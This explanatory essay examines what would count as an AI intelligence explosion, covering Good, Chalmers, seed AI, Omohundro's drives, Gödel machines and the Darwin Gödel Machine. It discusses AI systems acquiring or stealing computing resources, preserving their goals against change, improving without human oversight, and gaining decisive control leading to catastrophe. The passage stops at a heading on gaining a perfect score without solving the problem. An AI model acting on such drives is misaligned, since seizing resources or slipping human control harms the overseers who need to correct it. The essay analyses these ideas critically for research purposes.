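# When would an AI system count as having reached an intelligence explosion? Generality, self-modification, resource control and goal direction

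## The four conditions and what they are meant to establish

An intelligence explosion is accelerating growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI systems' own work on AI. It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to produce a better system, which then does the same work better. Many people call such an explosion "the singularity", but that word is also used more loosely. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) found people using it for any ever faster technological change with unpredictable results, for a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and for an explosion in which machines design better machines. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) observed that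 people were still arguing without a shared definition, because none exists.

On one proposal, an intelligence explosion requires a system that meets four conditions: generality, self-modification, resource control and goal direction. The system must be general enough to rewrite its own code, and it must also direct its own development, control the resources it needs and pursue growth toward a large goal.

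### What each condition demands

Generality here means competence at every kind of task needed to improve the system. AI research involves programming, designing experiments, finding faults in data and judging which results to trust. If a system does only one of these jobs, even superbly, people still have to do the rest.

Self-modification means changing one's own code, weights or training method, or building one's successor. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers in a neural network that determine its behaviour. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the network that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Editing a scaffold is everyday programming, while changing the weights usually means another round of training on a lot of hardware. So "rewriting its own code" could mean anything from rewording a few instructions to training a new model, which costs far more.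 Self-modification also includes self-direction, which means choosing which changes to make. A system that only carries out changes people have chosen for it lacks self-direction.

Resource control is the ability to obtain and keep computing power, electricity and money without another party's continuing consent. An AI system that runs on a hundred thousand chips does not control them for as long as its owner can switch them off.

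Goal direction is behaviour that steers toward an outcome and adapts to obstacles, as when a commuter whose train breaks down looks for a bus. Under the proposal, the goal must also be large, meaning that more capability and more resources would always advance it further. The commuter's goal is small because it is complete on reaching the office. A collector who wants the biggest stamp collection in the world has a large goal, because more space and money would always help.

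No single author seems to have proposed the whole list, but each condition resembles an existing idea. Generality resembles the starting point of the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument, and self-modification resembles "seed AI", a design for a system that improves itself from a modest start. Resource control resembles the old objection that feedback loops run out of energy and money. Goal direction resembles the argument that a system with almost any ambitious aim has reason to improve itself and acquire resources.

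### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good began by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any person could.

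Good moved from there to the explosion in one sentence, and Chalmers spelled out the step between. If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that. Human intelligence falls far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make. Good expected that first machine by 2000.

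The argument's weak point is its assumption that each machine will be better at designing machines by enough to keep the series going, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. In his example, it could fail if a 10% gain in intelligence yielded only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would then keep improving forever without an explosion, because their total gain would level off at about 21% above the starting point. The four conditions don't rule this out, because they describe the system and not how hard the next improvement is to find.

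Good's argument covers less of the list than its reputation suggests. He states generality in a stronger form than the list requires, since his machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, not only those that AI research needs. He also states self-modification, in the form of building a successor, but says only that the machine could do this. He assumes that it would, which means assuming some goal direction, either the machine's own or that of whoever gives it orders. He recognizes that a machine might not build a successor, and mentions a science-fiction story in which one refuses to design a better machine. He replies that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment, but doesn't discuss where the equipment would come from. His argument does not include resource control or any large goal.

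Good's account may even point the other way. Chalmers's quotation of Good's passage stops just before a proviso that Vinge (1993) includes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*: the machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Because this proviso applies to the claim about the last invention and not to the explosion, Good's account allows for an explosion in which people still control the resources and give the orders.

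Chalmers qualified his argument with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, since people may decide against building such machines, or the machines may be disinclined to build successors. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to prevent an explosion. He conceded that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines.

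Chalmers requires less than the four-part list does. He requires only that electricity be available, whereas the list requires the system to control it. If a company keeps paying the power bill, the defeater is absent even though the system controls nothing. Motivation is similar, since a system that builds a better successor because its owner asked for one needs no large goal of its own.

Sources also disagree about whether an explosion requires generality. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, names one absolute prerequisite, an artificial general intelligence smart enough to understand its own design. Chalmers's argument requires only a "self-amplifying" capacity, such as programming ability, where an increase in the capacity makes a system proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Increasingly capable AI programmers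 would matter to the rest of the world only to the extent that their other abilities improved too, and he leaves open how closely those abilities are tied to programming. If Chalmers is right, an explosion could start from something narrower than general intelligence, and generality would determine how far it spread.

### Prerequisites, signs or a definition

The four conditions can be read in three ways. One way is as prerequisites for an intelligence explosion, which could not start unless all four were met. A single explosion without one of them would disprove this reading, but a system might meet all four and still not undergo an explosion.

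The four conditions could instead be signs by which an observer recognises an explosion, as a doctor recognises measles by the rash. Signs can have exceptions. If a few patients have the rash without measles, the rash is a less reliable sign but still a useful one.

The four conditions could instead be a definition, so that any system that meets them has reached an intelligence explosion because that is what the term means. No discovery about AI could then show the list to be false, and its only possible flaw would be that it describes something nobody cares about.

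A hypothetical system meets all four conditions. It runs on computers it bought with money it earned, rewrites its training method as it sees fit, and aims to prove as much mathematics as possible. Its gains shrink as in Chalmers's dwindling series, and the total levels off at about 21%. If the four conditions define an intelligence explosion, this system has reached one. If they are only prerequisites, it has not, because diminishing returns stopped it. An observer who treated the conditions as signs of an explosion would have raised a false alarm.

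The word "requires" in the proposal favours the prerequisite reading. That reading is also the one a real case could disprove, so it is the most useful to test against evidence.

### Judging by speed instead

A rival approach looks only at how fast capability grows and ignores what the system is like. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 definition, a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it permanently transforms human life. This definition doesn't require any machine to own its computers or have its own aims. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made a similar forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects automated AI research to compress so much progress into a single year that, by 2030 and possibly much sooner, AI systems will be at least as good as the best human experts in every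 field.

Chalmers reports an early version of the argument about speed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit inside four years, though physical limits would stop the process long before that. The generation time, which is the time from one system to its improved successor, shrinks with each doubling. Chalmers calls the result a speed explosion and holds that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since a machine can run a thousand times faster without being any more intelligent.

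The approach is practical because an observer can apply it to a company or a whole industry without first settling what any system wants. But growth alone does not reveal its cause. Capability might rise faster because investors doubled their spending, with AI systems contributing very little. Whether growth is accelerating also depends on the unit of measurement. Scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years show acceleration when measured in points, because the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, but steady growth when measured in doublings, at one a year. Chalmers makes the same point about Good's argument, noting that for any measure of intelligence on which it works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. Anyone claiming acceleration therefore needs to state the unit and explain why it matters.

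Some writers reject speed as the test. TechCentral quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." For Vinge, the essence was superhuman intelligence, and without it there would be only a glut of technical riches. Others combine speed with other conditions. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told TechCentral that the term often refers to the point at which AI systems improve their own capabilities so rapidly that progress becomes hard to predict, understand or control. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the explosion as a matter of growth rates, which depend on how much extra thinking power a system gains by using thinking power to improve itself, and also has a section on the minimal conditions for setting one off.

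An intelligence explosion can be defined as accelerating growth that comes from AI systems' own work. This definition combines speed and cause but doesn't include resource control or large goals, so whether an explosion could happen without them remains an empirical question.

### Separable and testable conditions

Two conditions are separable when a system can meet one without the other. Sometimes one condition requires another, but the reverse isn't true. If IEET is right that a system must understand its own design before an explosion can begin, then explosive self-modification requires generality, but a very general system might never modify its own weights. Evolution, which Chalmers mentions, produced more intelligent creatures from less intelligent ones through variation and selection, without a plan or any understanding of what it was changing. He counts it as an indirect example at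 best, because he wants "creation" to mean something more direct. Evolution was also extremely slow, so it is decent evidence that intelligence can increase without goal direction but weak evidence about explosions.

A condition is testable when someone can name in advance an observation that would show whether a system meets it. Resource control seems easy to test, since an evaluator could cancel the system's account and see whether it keeps running. To test goal direction, the evaluator could block the system's usual route to a goal and see what it does. Large goals are harder to test, because a system that gathers more and more computing power might have the goal of completing one enormous calculation or of gathering computing power without limit, and its behaviour would look the same until the calculation ended.

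Self-modification may be a matter of degree, though Shivam treats it as a yes-or-no condition in *AI singularity explained* (Business Standard, 2026). He describes recursive self-improvement as a machine improving its own successor without a human directing the work, and calls it a threshold that people can in principle check. In practice, a person and the system may share the directing. If the system proposes twenty experiments, a person picks three, and the system runs them and writes the code, somebody has to decide how large a share of the work the system must do to meet the condition.

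With a real case, it helps to ask which conditions the system meets, who supplied whatever it lacked, and whether progress accelerated. The second question affects what the case can refute. Suppose progress accelerated, but the system had no control over its resources because a company paid for everything. The case would refute the claim that the system itself must control the resources, but not the claim that someone must provide them. A case without acceleration cannot refute the claim that the conditions are prerequisites for an intelligence explosion, whichever conditions the system met. It can still show that a system can meet one condition without meeting another, or that a test for one of them works.

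## Seed AI: one system designed to meet all four conditions

Seed AI is the closest design in the literature to a system that meets all four conditions. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. The definition explicitly includes self-modification, and Yudkowsky's explanation of it adds generality, but the definition leaves out resource control and large goals. In 2002 he expected extra hardware to come from falling prices or from funders impressed by the project's results, so people would still be paying for it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sketched a scenario in which the AI itself buys or steals access to far more hardware. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro offers a reason why an AI might move from the first scenario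 to the second. He argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to improve itself and acquire resources.

### What the system has to understand about itself

A program can improve code without understanding it. An optimizing compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster. If it compiles its own code, it may run faster, but it will find no more improvements than before, because the added speed gives it no new optimization techniques.

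Yudkowsky puts the compiler at the lowest of four stages. At the second stage, a system understands what a piece of code is for, so it can tell that two differently written routines do the same job. At the third, it can trace a measure of its own thinking, such as how quickly it retrieves a concept, to the algorithm responsible, then invent and test a replacement. At the fourth, it has a concept of intelligence as something the whole system produces, and it can follow that concept down through its own thought processes to its source code. It could then invent a new mental process and fit it in among the others, though its inventions might be worse than what the programmers had already installed.

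Yudkowsky thought general intelligence was necessary because he pictured intelligence as many specialised parts that depend on one another, so anyone who rewrites one part has to know what it contributes to the rest. A fixed routine also runs out of improvements to make. Yudkowsky's test is whether each set of improvements reveals enough new ones to reach the next level of ability. A compiler fails this test immediately. A system that searches more cleverly gets further, but may need exponentially more computing power for each further improvement of the same size. He concluded that self-improvement would be a result of having an intelligent system and could not be an easy way to build one.

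Yudkowsky weakened the requirement in two places, though. A designer might give an AI a built-in sense for code, much as people have a visual cortex for images. He compared human programmers, who lack such a sense, to a blind painter placing one pixel at a time. An AI that had it might surpass people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. He also conceded that general cognition might not be required in theory, since evolution produced intelligence without it. He recommended aiming for general intelligence first as a strategy, but did not claim it was the only route.

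### How little might be enough

By 2013 Yudkowsky was arguing that Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start an intelligence explosion but far more than was needed. Natural selection produced human beings without any understanding, through a brute-force search of roughly 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms on a naive estimate. At the other extreme, he imagined an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in parallel, and reasoned that if it couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either.

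Between these extremes, an AI might make poorer design decisions than human computer scientists and still outperform them by making many more. It could also use each improvement immediately to design the next, whereas *Homo erectus* did not use its brain to design later brains. Yudkowsky's median guess was that an explosion would take much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than the fast von Neumann. He said he based this guess mostly on ignorance.

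He also took the opposite possibility seriously. Mice would do little better than chance at modifying mice, and an AI below the level of a competent computer scientist might be just as useless at modifying AI. People would then have to do the work until the system reached that level. Which possibility is right depends on whether the ability to improve AI grows gradually with intelligence or stays near zero until some threshold.

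On either view, the system need not be good at everything. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that excels at computer science but is still poor at manipulating people. That system could meet the generality condition, which requires only competence at improving AI, but might fail to persuade anyone to buy it more chips.

### How a goal could bring in two other conditions

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The word doesn't imply urges or feelings.

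Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) argues that a powerful enough AI system has a reason to improve itself, whatever its goal is and whether it is a neural network or a theorem prover. The system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and these include changing its own software or hardware. A more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning helps with everything the system does afterwards. The system also has a reason to acquire computing power, energy and money, because having more of them makes most goals easier to reach.

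The more work a system has left, the stronger its reason to upgrade. Suppose an upgrade takes two hours and cuts the time needed for the remaining work by 10%. It saves time only if more than 20 hours of work remain. A system with an hour left should finish the work without upgrading, while a system trying to prove as much mathematics as possible should nearly always upgrade. A few goals give a system reason not to upgrade. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the goals of using as few resources as possible and of being as unintelligent as possible.

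If Omohundro is right, goal direction is not cleanly separable from self-modification and resource control, because a capable system with a large goal would attempt both. Those attempts could still fail. A system on a computer with no network connection, for example, might look for servers to rent and never reach one. Self-modification and resource control do not require goal direction in turn, since a system may rewrite its code simply because an engineer instructed it to. A system also needs some generality before its goal would lead it to attempt either. A chess program steers toward checkmate and adapts to every reply, but it represents only the board and not the computer it runs on, so it cannot look for a faster computer.

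### Having a reason and acting on it

The most damaging objection is that a system won't necessarily seek more resources just because they would be useful. Most novelists could write more if they had a private income, but few set out to acquire one. A system's behaviour depends on which plans it generates and how it weighs them, and its designers and training influence both.

*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* quotes and disputes a reply from Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk. (Instrumental convergence is the thesis that different goals call for the same means.) Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some extremely ambitious technical goal. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, even though nobody had designed it with ill will. In his view, the danger comes from the task itself. If he is right, most plans that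 work may involve gathering resources, and a system could adopt one without any particular desire for power.

The reply answers the view that only a power-hungry machine would seek power. It does not predict how real systems will behave, because they do not choose plans at random. Training makes some plans more likely than others, and only observation can show whether the more likely ones involve acquiring computers. Omohundro's qualification, "unless explicitly counteracted", already allows for training that suppresses the tendency. The remaining disagreement is over whether the tendency appears when nobody has tried to produce or prevent it.

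Attempts to derive that default from pure theory have had mixed results. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study the rational choices of an agent whose basic desires are picked at random. He found a bias toward choices that leave less to chance and another toward keeping one's present desires. The first bias could favour buying computers when they make a plan more reliable, but count against it when getting them is a gamble. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that any such derivation first needs an account of what it is for an action to "promote" a goal, and that neither probability-based nor fit-based accounts will support the alarming conclusions.

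Another dispute concerns whether a rational agent would protect its goal from change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that it need not, because failing to pursue a goal is irrational only while the agent has that goal. Defenders of goal preservation answer that the agent makes the decision while it still has the goal, and can foresee that dropping the goal would leave it unachieved. Gallow's second bias supports them. The dispute matters for seed AI because its designers would need the original goal to survive every rewrite. Otherwise, a system could begin with a large goal and lose it after a few generations, while its successors kept improving for some other reason or stopped.

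### An earlier list of requirements

Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in *Large Language Models*, turned the drives into a checklist. They took four goals from Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and used them as criteria for a model that could start and sustain an intelligence explosion:

- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the system keeps its core objectives stable
- intelligence enhancement
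- resource acquisition

Generality is missing from the list only because their definition of the singularity already includes it, starting from a system that matches or surpasses people in virtually all domains. Intelligence enhancement corresponds to self-modification, and resource acquisition to resource control, though a system can have resource acquisition as a goal while owning nothing. The first two items describe what a system needs to keep pursuing a goal over a long period.

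Ishizaki and Sugiyama's theoretical design shows how this could work with a language model. The model writes its own tasks, answers them and grades the answers. Training on the preferred answers produces the next version. The designers supply the four goals through the grading instructions, which tell the model to judge how well each answer serves them. The designers also supply the hardware, because Ishizaki and Sugiyama assume that plenty of computing power is available. A system built this way would aim to control resources while depending on others for its hardware.

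One proposed threshold compares the complexity of the programs that version *t* of a model can write, *c(t)*, with the complexity of the code for the model's entire training, γ. When *c(t)* exceeds γ, the model can write a training program for its own successor. If *c(t)* levels off below γ, that never happens. The threshold is testable to the extent that anyone can measure the complexity of a program. But passing it would show only that a model can write a program as complex as the one that produced it, not that the successor would be any better.

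### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers doesn't specify a design. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The first premise is that there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries. He gives two arguments for it. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster.

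The second premise is that AI will lead to AI+ within decades. This depends on people building the first AI by what he calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning qualifies, since researchers can usually find a better learning algorithm or extend the training. Brain simulation on its own doesn't qualify, because a more accurate simulation copies the brain more faithfully but is no more intelligent than the original.

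The third premise gets from AI+ to AI++ through Good's series of ever better designers, in which each system is more intelligent than its creator by at least the same margin. If that margin is a ratio, reaching a hundred times the starting intelligence takes 49 generations at 10% per generation, or seven if intelligence doubles each time. The proportionality thesis therefore has to hold only for that many generations, which is much easier to believe than that it holds forever.

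All three of Chalmers's premises carry the qualification "absent defeaters". He counts as defeaters only things that keep systems from using a capacity they already have. If anything that prevents a singularity counted, his conclusion would be close to trivial, amounting to the claim that a singularity happens unless something stops it. A lack of resources or motivation can therefore interrupt an intelligence explosion, but neither resources nor motivation is part of how he defines an explosion.

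A footnote shows that this classification is fragile. A resource shortage might count as an unfavourable circumstance, or it might mean that the system never had the capacity, just as it is unclear whether a skilled engineer without a workshop is able to build an engine. Chalmers says the answer matters little for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for the four-part list. On the first reading somebody has to provide the resources, while on the second they are part of the description of the system.

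Chalmers comes closer to the four conditions when he discusses motivation. He says an advocate of the singularity might reply that a single AI+ that greatly values creating a still better AI+ is enough to overcome any reluctance. He accepts that this may be right if such a system comes first, but earlier systems may hold it in check. A machine with such a goal would therefore be one way to overcome reluctance, and an explosion could happen without one if nobody was reluctant.

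### Bostrom's crossover

A seed AI depends on its programmers at first but is meant to stop needing them eventually. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the crossover as the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it.

Yudkowsky had come close to the idea twelve years earlier. He listed stages in which the AI's contribution grows while the programmers remain ahead, then remarked that the obvious next stages, equality and an AI lead, were taboo subjects in the field. In one of his stages, the AI has taken over a significant portion of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress. Comparing how much work each side does would therefore give the wrong answer about when the crossover happens.

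Measuring who causes the progress is hard because the AI and the laboratory's staff help each other. Suppose that in a month the staff could raise a test score by 2 points without the AI, the AI could raise it by 1 point without the staff, and together they could raise it by 10. Removing the AI would reduce the gain by 8 points, while removing the staff would reduce it by 9. By this measure each is responsible for most of the progress, so there is no single answer to whose actions mainly drive it.

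A stricter question is whether the system can keep improving without human programmers. Yudkowsky's term for the point beyond which this is possible is "open-ended self-improvement". A laboratory could test for it by having staff stop contributing for a period fixed in advance and observing whether the system keeps finding improvements or levels off. The laboratory would have to accept the lost working time and the risk of leaving the system to itself.

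The first nuclear reactor shows the kind of change observers would look for. As Yudkowsky tells it, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a control rod out in stages in December 1942. At each stage the neutron level rose and then flattened. After the last pull it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes, until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Anyone watching only the neutron level would have had to wait to learn which rise would continue. Fermi could announce it beforehand because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve an AI. Until somebody does, observers will probably recognise a crossover some time after it has happened.

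A system could pass the crossover without meeting the other conditions. A company could pay for its electricity throughout, and the system could be working toward a goal its owner had set. Progress might not accelerate either, since a system could do all its own improving slowly.

### Adding up the conditions

Putting several requirements in a row makes an outcome look unlikely, and critics of fast takeoff, a sudden leap to overwhelming capability, have often used that effect. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out such a chain in six links:

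1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It already has the knowledge needed for a catastrophe, or it lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly or slowly.
4. It turns knowledge into decisive control quickly or slowly.
5. Knowledge and control together make it capable of causing a catastrophe.
6. It misuses that capability quickly, eventually or never.

"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks. The chain begins with a superintelligence, so it describes what might follow an intelligence explosion, not the explosion itself. Luuk claims only that the fast option at every link is sufficient for a fast catastrophe, and allows for slower routes and for accidents.

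Luuk's simulation tests how much other people's control slows a capable system. An agent works through candidate ideas, most of them worthless, and its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best one available instead of picking at random. In a digital setting with quick tests, an agent with a probability of 0.9 finished in an average of 10.5 time units, against 90.3 for an agent with 0.1. He then made ten of the most important steps wait for authorisation. The averages rose to 51.5 and 146, which cut the better agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Waiting for authorisation increased the better agent's time by a larger proportion because it had wasted so little time before.

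That result supports the idea that needing other people's consent can slow progress. It is weaker evidence about intelligence explosions, because each agent's intelligence stays fixed throughout the run. Confirming some ideas makes others available, which Luuk presents as a small-scale version of self-improvement, but no agent gets better at choosing among them. He also keeps the time per test constant and calls this the model's strongest assumption.

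Luuk attaches no probabilities to his links. The arithmetic for the four conditions is simple but easy to misuse. Suppose a future system has a 50% chance of meeting each condition, a figure picked only for convenience. If the conditions are independent, the chance that it meets all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

If Omohundro's argument is right, the four conditions are not independent. Suppose generality and goal direction still have a 50% chance each and are independent of each other. Suppose also that a goal-directed system has a 90% chance of self-modification and a 90% chance of resource control, while a system without goal direction has a 10% chance of each. Each condition on its own still has a 50% chance, because half of 90% plus half of 10% is 50%. But the chance of all four is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 20.25%, more than three times the earlier figure.

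This calculation is too generous to Omohundro, because he predicts only that systems will make the attempt. If 90% is the chance that a goal-directed system tries, and 60% of attempts at self-modification and 30% of attempts at resource control succeed, the chances of success are 54% and 27%. The chance of all four conditions then falls to about 3.6%, which is below the figure for independent conditions. These estimates depend heavily on how well owners guard their computers, which a theory of rational goals doesn't cover.

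If the conditions are prerequisites, any such percentage is only a ceiling on the probability of an explosion, and the ceiling is higher if the system doesn't have to meet all four itself. If a company can supply the resources and the goal, the system needs only generality and self-modification. With an independent 50% chance of meeting each condition, the ceiling then rises from 6.25% to 25%. It could be higher still if the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler are right to doubt that one system would do all the work.

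## AlphaGo Zero and the Darwin Gödel Machine: self-improvement in one domain

No one has yet built a seed AI. The self-improving programs that researchers have built work in one domain or a few, and each can change only part of itself. Among the early examples, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, improved the fastest. It taught itself Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Within days it was stronger than any human player, but it could do nothing except play Go.

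### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are random too. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that then runs without human help:

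1. Before each move, a search program uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. The moves it settles on are usually much stronger than the network's first guesses.
2. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules of Go determine the winner. Each round consists of 25,000 games.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's guesses move closer to the search's choices, and its predictions closer to the actual results.
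4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search produces better examples for training the next network.

The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips against its opponent's 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals online by 60 games to 0.

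Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to imitate expert human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

### What AlphaGo Zero could not change

The loop changed only the network's weights. People wrote the search program, the learning algorithm and the rules of the game, designed the network around a square grid, and supplied the computers.

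Some of these fixed parts mattered a great deal. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The version trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 with the search and 3,055 when its network chose moves without it, so the search added more than 2,100 points. Silver and colleagues compared the new network design with AlphaGo Lee's and found that one change added over 600 points and another added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero could not have made either change, because it had no way to redesign its network.

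AlphaGo Zero went further than a compiler that compiles itself, since each improvement helped to produce the next. But learning stronger moves did not improve its method of learning. It also lacked self-direction, because a fixed formula determined every change to its weights. Its goal of winning was small, and each victory completed it.

Rapid improvement in one domain is a poor sign of an intelligence explosion. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman strength in a day and a half, but only at Go. Go is also unusually easy to improve at without generality, because a program can play millions of games quickly and the rules always determine the winner. AI research doesn't offer such quick practice or such clear results.

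### The Gödel machine's demand for proof

The Gödel machine could change far more of itself, but it exists only in theory. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it proves the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with axioms, statements it takes as true. According to *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), they describe its hardware, its original software and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. The designers also give it a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, such as the total reward it can expect over a series of tasks. A proof searcher then tries pairs, each with a proof and a new program. When it finds a valid proof that switching to the new program will raise expected utility,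 the machine switches. The machine can also replace the proof searcher, since it is part of the code.

Before Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself, it must prove that the new program is better than the old one and that switching now is better than continuing to search for alternatives. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can never get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. But if its axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine can make a harmful change even when its proof is valid.

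The demand for proof has also kept the machine theoretical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that writes code and gains a new tool for running tests. The tool might help, or it might confuse the language model inside the program, depending on how the model was trained and what task it faces. Nobody has axioms from which to prove which will happen.

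Finding a proof would also take far too long. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes the approach as considering every string of source code up to some length and selecting one that provably helps. There are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of just 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

Even with unlimited computing power, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could miss useful improvements to itself. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes Schmidhuber's acknowledgement that the machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

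### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which is a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. It tries out changes to the agent and records how well each one works. The first agent in the experiment was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files.

An archive stores every version that can still edit code. Each round has four steps:

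1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is its number of working children, its weight in the draw is

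1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

A childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5. After it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. Weak agents therefore always have a chance of being chosen as parents. This is useful because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their own parents.

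Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems reported in real Python software, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The share of tasks the agents solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing specific text, and had begun making several attempts at a task and using a model to pick the best.

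### Where the gains came from

In one comparison run, the original agent made every change, so better agents never did the editing. That version still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. By this comparison, an ordinary search for better scaffolds produced 19 points of the 30-point gain, and self-modification added the other 11.

In another run, the system had no archive, always built on its latest working version, and reached only 23.0%. Removing the archive therefore lowered the score more than removing self-modification did. People had designed the archive, and the system could not change it.

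These splits are rough because the full system also had more money spent on it. One full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of these comparison runs cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full run three times on Polyglot, a much cheaper benchmark, and got an average of 40.7% on a subset of tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so at least the Polyglot result was not a lucky run.

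To count as general, the improvements also had to work with other language models. They did on SWE-bench, where the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the benefit nearly disappeared. The original agent scored 35.6% with the same model, and the evolved agent scored 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence of general improvement, but a gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence.

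The language models' weights, the rules for choosing parents, the instructions given to o1 and the benchmarks all stayed fixed throughout. Zhang and colleagues say that agents could in principle rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but left this for later work because training is expensive.

### A perfect score without solving the problem

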